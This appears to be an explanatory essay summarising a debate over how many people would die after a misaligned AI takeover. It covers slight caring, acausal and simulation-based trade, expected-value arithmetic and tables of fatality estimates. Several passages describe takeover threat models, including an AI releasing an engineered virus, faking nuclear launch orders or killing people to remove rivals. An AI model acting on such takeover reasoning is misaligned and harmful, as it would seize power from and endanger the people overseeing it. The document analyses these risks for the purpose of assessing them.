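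Christiano answers that someone who wants to help another creature normally drops a plan if the creature hates it. People can speak, and nearly all of them would object to being killed. This answer works well for killing but less well for gradual changes. As Soares points out, people might agree to each step and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

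A participant in the same discussion doubted that any concern for existing creatures would survive careful reflection, and asked why anyone would favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that an AI could create. Christiano replied that this is a claim about what humans would want after long thought, and that he doesn't expect them to discard 99% of their kindness. Someone else argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid changing itself in ways it could see would be horrifying. But the participant who raised the doubt was worried about changes that would horrify people and look fine to the AI.

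Another participant hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. An AI could feel the same about people. It might be unwilling to hurt anyone and still see no reason for humanity to continue, although it would presumably let those already alive live out their lives.

A commenter objected to Greenblatt that if AIs reliably came with some respect for the wishes of existing beings, developers would only need to strengthen it, and alignment would be nearly solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans have some of this respect even though they were not deliberately given it. The objection also assumes that developers could find the preference and strengthen it. Slight caring that arose in an AI by accident could save people's lives after a takeover even if it had been no use to developers beforehand.

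### A share of everything, or the price of a galaxy

An AI that preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still never choose the living one. The commenter who objected that even one galaxy would be very useful to an AI compared this to buying fruit. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, you would buy peaches every time, rather than apples 1% of the time, unless you wanted some variety. Likewise, an AI choosing between a living Earth and a galaxy would take the galaxy, however many galaxies it already had.

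Greenblatt replies that this describes a slight preference rather than slight caring. Slight caring, as he uses the term, would persist after an AI learned how enormous its resources were. He argues that people often behave this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare humans, because it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first.

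The two kinds of concern differ enormously, as an example from a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* shows. In the example, an AI loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, the value of eight million stars. The reader concludes that such an AI would slow its industrial expansion to keep people alive.

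But each year of delay puts about 360 billion stars out of reach. The longest delay that this AI would accept is therefore

(8 × 10⁹) / (3.6 × 10¹¹ × 1,000) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ years

or about 12 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person as much as nearly four stars. By contrast, an AI that was willing to give up a billionth of the reachable universe would wait five and a half years. Both AIs care about people, and if asked, both would say they would rather not kill anyone.

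The commenter with the peaches also imagined an AI that replaces galaxies with other things, one of which is a preserved Earth. The AI chooses partly at random and favours the options it values more. Suppose it picks Earth one time in a billion. With 20 billion galaxies to replace, it would pick Earth about 20 times. If it had to pick Earth twice in a row to carry out the plan, the expected number of preserved Earths would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁸, because the AI would nearly always change its mind halfway. A preference that shows up in quick answers could therefore disappear from long projects. However, the example depends on the AI choosing at random, and an AI that had firmly decided to preserve Earth wouldn't keep reconsidering.

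Another commenter called it bonkers to expect a superintelligence to give up a fixed fraction of its resources no matter how much it could achieve with it. The commenter argued that people do this because they are bad at grasping large numbers, and that the same habit would damage an AI's other abilities. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that a superintelligence wouldn't value resources in proportion to their amount, or would care about more than how matter ends up.

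Both sides are right about some AIs. The peach example fits an AI with a linear goal, while an AI with a sharply curved goal might spare Earth even if it compared the planet directly with a galaxy. People's behaviour is weak evidence for Greenblatt's side, because nobody has ever had a galaxy's worth of resources to give up. His definition also settles less than it seems to, because it counts only concern that would lead an AI to give up a billionth of its resources. This makes it more likely that slight caring would be enough, but less likely that an AI would have it.

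An AI willing to give up some resources to save humanity might still not do it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations hardly ever pursue very small aims unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these would take few resources. An AI might likewise want to save humanity and never get around to it, though he considers this unlikely. An AI that was extremely impatient or racing rival AIs could also be unwilling to accept the delay that saving humanity would cause.

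### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. Greenblatt hopes an AI would have a slight motivation to spare people, and he tentatively attributes about 60% of that hope to such trades and 40% to the AI's own concern.

Aliens are the simplest possible buyers. An AI spreading through space might keep humans in case it met another civilisation that valued them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell records of human brains to aliens. But the people would have died first, and he says this isn't what most people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

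Other proposals don't require the buyer and the AI ever to meet. Christiano suggests that people who kept control of their own AIs, somewhere else in a very large universe, could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity. They could then reward the simulated AIs that behaved kindly. An AI that had really won couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation. Suppose it put the chance at one in a thousand, and that the reward was worth a millionth of everything it hoped to gain. The expected reward would be

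10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹

which would balance the loss of a billionth of its resources.

*Acausal trade* goes further because it needs no simulations or contact. If two identical copies of a program in separate rooms are each deciding whether to do the other a favour, both will make the same choice, so each has a reason to be generous. Distant agents that reason in similar ways might cooperate for the same reason. An AI could then spare humans because it expects agents elsewhere who care about beings like us to reason similarly and do something it wants.

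Soares says that one version of this idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. His more specific objection to trade is that someone has to give up resources to save us. He asks why distant benefactors would use them for that rather than, say, to commission giant gold obelisks. The reader of Greenblatt's post who gave the points example has a similar doubt, because aliens would need to be kind in a very particular way, so sad about the loss of humans that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for it.

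Greenblatt replies that it would be enough if a tiny fraction of all powerful beings gave up a modest part of their resources. But a commenter pointed out that some of these beings might prefer an untouched frozen copy of humanity to a living population, and that an AI could offer stored people to more buyers. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans consider about as bad as death. He also thinks keeping people in their bodies would delay the AI little more than uploading them, since it would have to round them up either way.

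Trade is the hardest part of this argument to check because nobody can observe the other parties or find out what they would want in exchange. An AI would also have to accept this kind of reasoning before its factories made Earth unlivable.

### Are people too dangerous to keep?

An AI that wanted nothing on Earth could still want to kill the people there because, as Soares argues, they might build a rival to it. Access to resources in space would not remove this motive, and might even strengthen it, because the AI would have more to lose.

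Christiano and Shulman reply that guarding people would take very few resources, which seems right if the AI has secure control of the planet. Building a superintelligence takes chip factories, power stations and data centres, which are hard to hide from an AI that controls all the world's industry. Shulman adds that the guards would just be more copies of the systems that protected the AI everywhere else.

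The situation is different for a weaker AI in the middle of a takeover. Christiano says it might carry out threats to make people back down, or find it hard to be sure of its safety without killing them. One commenter under Greenblatt's post expects a rogue AI to release an engineered virus once there are enough robots to replace human workers. Another fears that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking launch orders. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

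Slight caring would be almost useless in these cases. Suppose killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. To spare them, the AI would have to forgo that gain, which is a million times more than it would give up for people if its limit was a billionth. Greenblatt agrees that only strong concern, perhaps as one of the AI's main aims, would do much to prevent such killing.

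But mass killing might not help the AI. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. He thinks killing large numbers of people would hardly have improved the AIs' prospects in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, because they gain control gradually and an early massacre would only have provoked a stronger response. Commenters objected that coup leaders need subjects to rule and foreign buyers for their exports, while an AI would need neither. That is true of an AI with enough robots, but until then it would need people to run the power stations and mines. The most dangerous time may therefore come when an AI no longer needs human workers but is not yet safe from human weapons.

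John Clark Levin, who published a short reply to Greenblatt in 2026, also doubts that people would die passively as industry spread. He argues that people would fight desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. If he is right, some people whom slight caring could have saved from the effects of industry would instead die in a war that it could not prevent. His argument applies best to sudden, obvious harm, since people might not organise against slow warming until they had little power left to resist.

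### Greenblatt's estimate, piece by piece

Greenblatt put numbers on these arguments in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". He guesses that if an AI takeover happened, about 50% of the people alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts something as a takeover only if misaligned AIs gain effectively all power and didn't get it through deals they honor.

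He begins with industrial expansion. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive at 85%, whether from their own concern or from trade. There is perhaps a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, races or failure to act. He lowers that figure to 15%, since he also sees a 30% chance of much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. The chance that some motivation exists and is enough is then

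0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

This leaves a 28% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. Greenblatt arrives at about 25%, partly because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. Extinction accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 16% of people |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | about 3% |
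| The takeover itself | 5% | about 21% |

(The last column is worked out from his other figures. The 3% assumes that about three-quarters of people would die in the cases he describes as having "many fatalities".)

The chance that humanity would survive all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. That makes extinction about 22% likely, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. Combining the last column in the same way gives deaths of about 36% where humanity survives, and he uses 35%. His total is therefore

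0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 85% he starts with. The next table varies that figure but keeps his 15% chance that slight motivation would fail. It leaves out the possibility that AIs don't want fast growth.

| Chance of at least slight motivation | Source of the figure | Chance that industry kills a large share of people |
|---|---|---|
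| 85% | Greenblatt's original guess | 28% |
| 50% | The lowest that Christiano finds reasonable for AIs' own concern | 57% |
| 35% | Greenblatt's later guess for AIs' own concern, without trade | 70% |
| 10–15% | The reader with the points example | 87–92% |

The reader in the last row splits that 10–15% by cause: about 1% for concern that comes from training, 1% for trade with humans in other worlds who solved alignment, and 5–10% for aliens. The reader gives training so little because training good enough to produce lasting concern for real people would probably have prevented the takeover. This argument would be strong if concern had to come from successful alignment work, but Christiano and Greenblatt expect it to arise mostly by accident.

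Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at about 75%, provided that the AIs took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%, almost the same as his original figure. Without trade it would be 35%, so his optimism depends largely on a kind of trade that many people in the debate reject.

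He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, from roughly 25% to 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If the extinction estimate also refers to industrial expansion, the same method gives a total chance of extinction of about 32%.

### Other estimates

Christiano's overall view is close to Greenblatt's. He gives a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. In a separate list of guesses from 2023, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people within ten years of powerful AI, so again about half of the takeovers he expects would kill most people. He warned readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next.

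Another commenter on Soares's post first guessed that a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. They later edited the comment to say that both outcomes were notably less likely.

Levin's estimate looks far more pessimistic. He expects either very few deaths or nearly total extinction, with little in between. He points out that among airliner accidents that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half. But the comparison is loose, and some disasters do fall in between. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. A superintelligence could kill much more thoroughly than a disease, but only if it intended to.

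His main figures are not conditional on takeover. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that a superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. He then says that expected deaths conditional on takeover come to about 89%. That number follows if about half of people die in the middle group and only the first two groups count as takeovers:

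(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%

This reading excludes a takeover that killed hardly anyone, while Greenblatt would include it. If ten of Levin's 63 points came from such takeovers, his figure would fall to about 70%. So his figure differs from Greenblatt's partly because they count different outcomes.

| Source | Conditional on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths |
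| Greenblatt | AI takeover | About 50% of people die; about a 25% chance of extinction |
| Participant under Soares's post, revised | AI takeover | 40% chance that more than half die; 20% chance that more than 99% die |
| Levin | Takeover, apparently leaving out bloodless ones | About 89% of people die |

They also define death differently. Greenblatt counts unwanted uploads and drastic unwanted changes to people as deaths, as well as extinction within 300 years of the takeover. The commenter on Soares's post did not count cases where an AI froze people's brains and later revived them, or where it let everyone live out a normal life but ended human civilisation.

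These are guesses by a few people who have read one another's arguments, so their agreement around 50% isn't independent confirmation. Soares and Yudkowsky, who have argued with them for years, expect almost everyone to die. Even Soares isn't sure he would assign more than 90% probability to the narrower claim that none of the ways an AI might care about weaker creatures would keep people alive.

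Larger surveys and tournaments don't cover quite the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave about 2.1% and 0.4%. Both groups therefore thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. But those catastrophes could include people using AI as a weapon in war or terrorism, so the results don't show what the forecasters expected after an AI takeover.

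Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer to one question was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question combined the two outcomes, so the answers don't show how many researchers expected people to survive under the control of AIs.

The people in this debate are concerned about more than survival. In his 2023 list, Christiano gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in the same period. At least 26 percentage points of the second figure must therefore come from futures in which most people survive. Greenblatt likewise expects that humans who survived a takeover would have lost their power, and that the long-term future would probably be much worse.

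The survivors might not have good lives either. A participant in the discussion with Christiano asked why, if a trillionth of an AI's motivation could be concern for weaker beings, another trillionth couldn't be enjoyment of power over them. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. He considers losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death to be about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what people do about the risk of a takeover.
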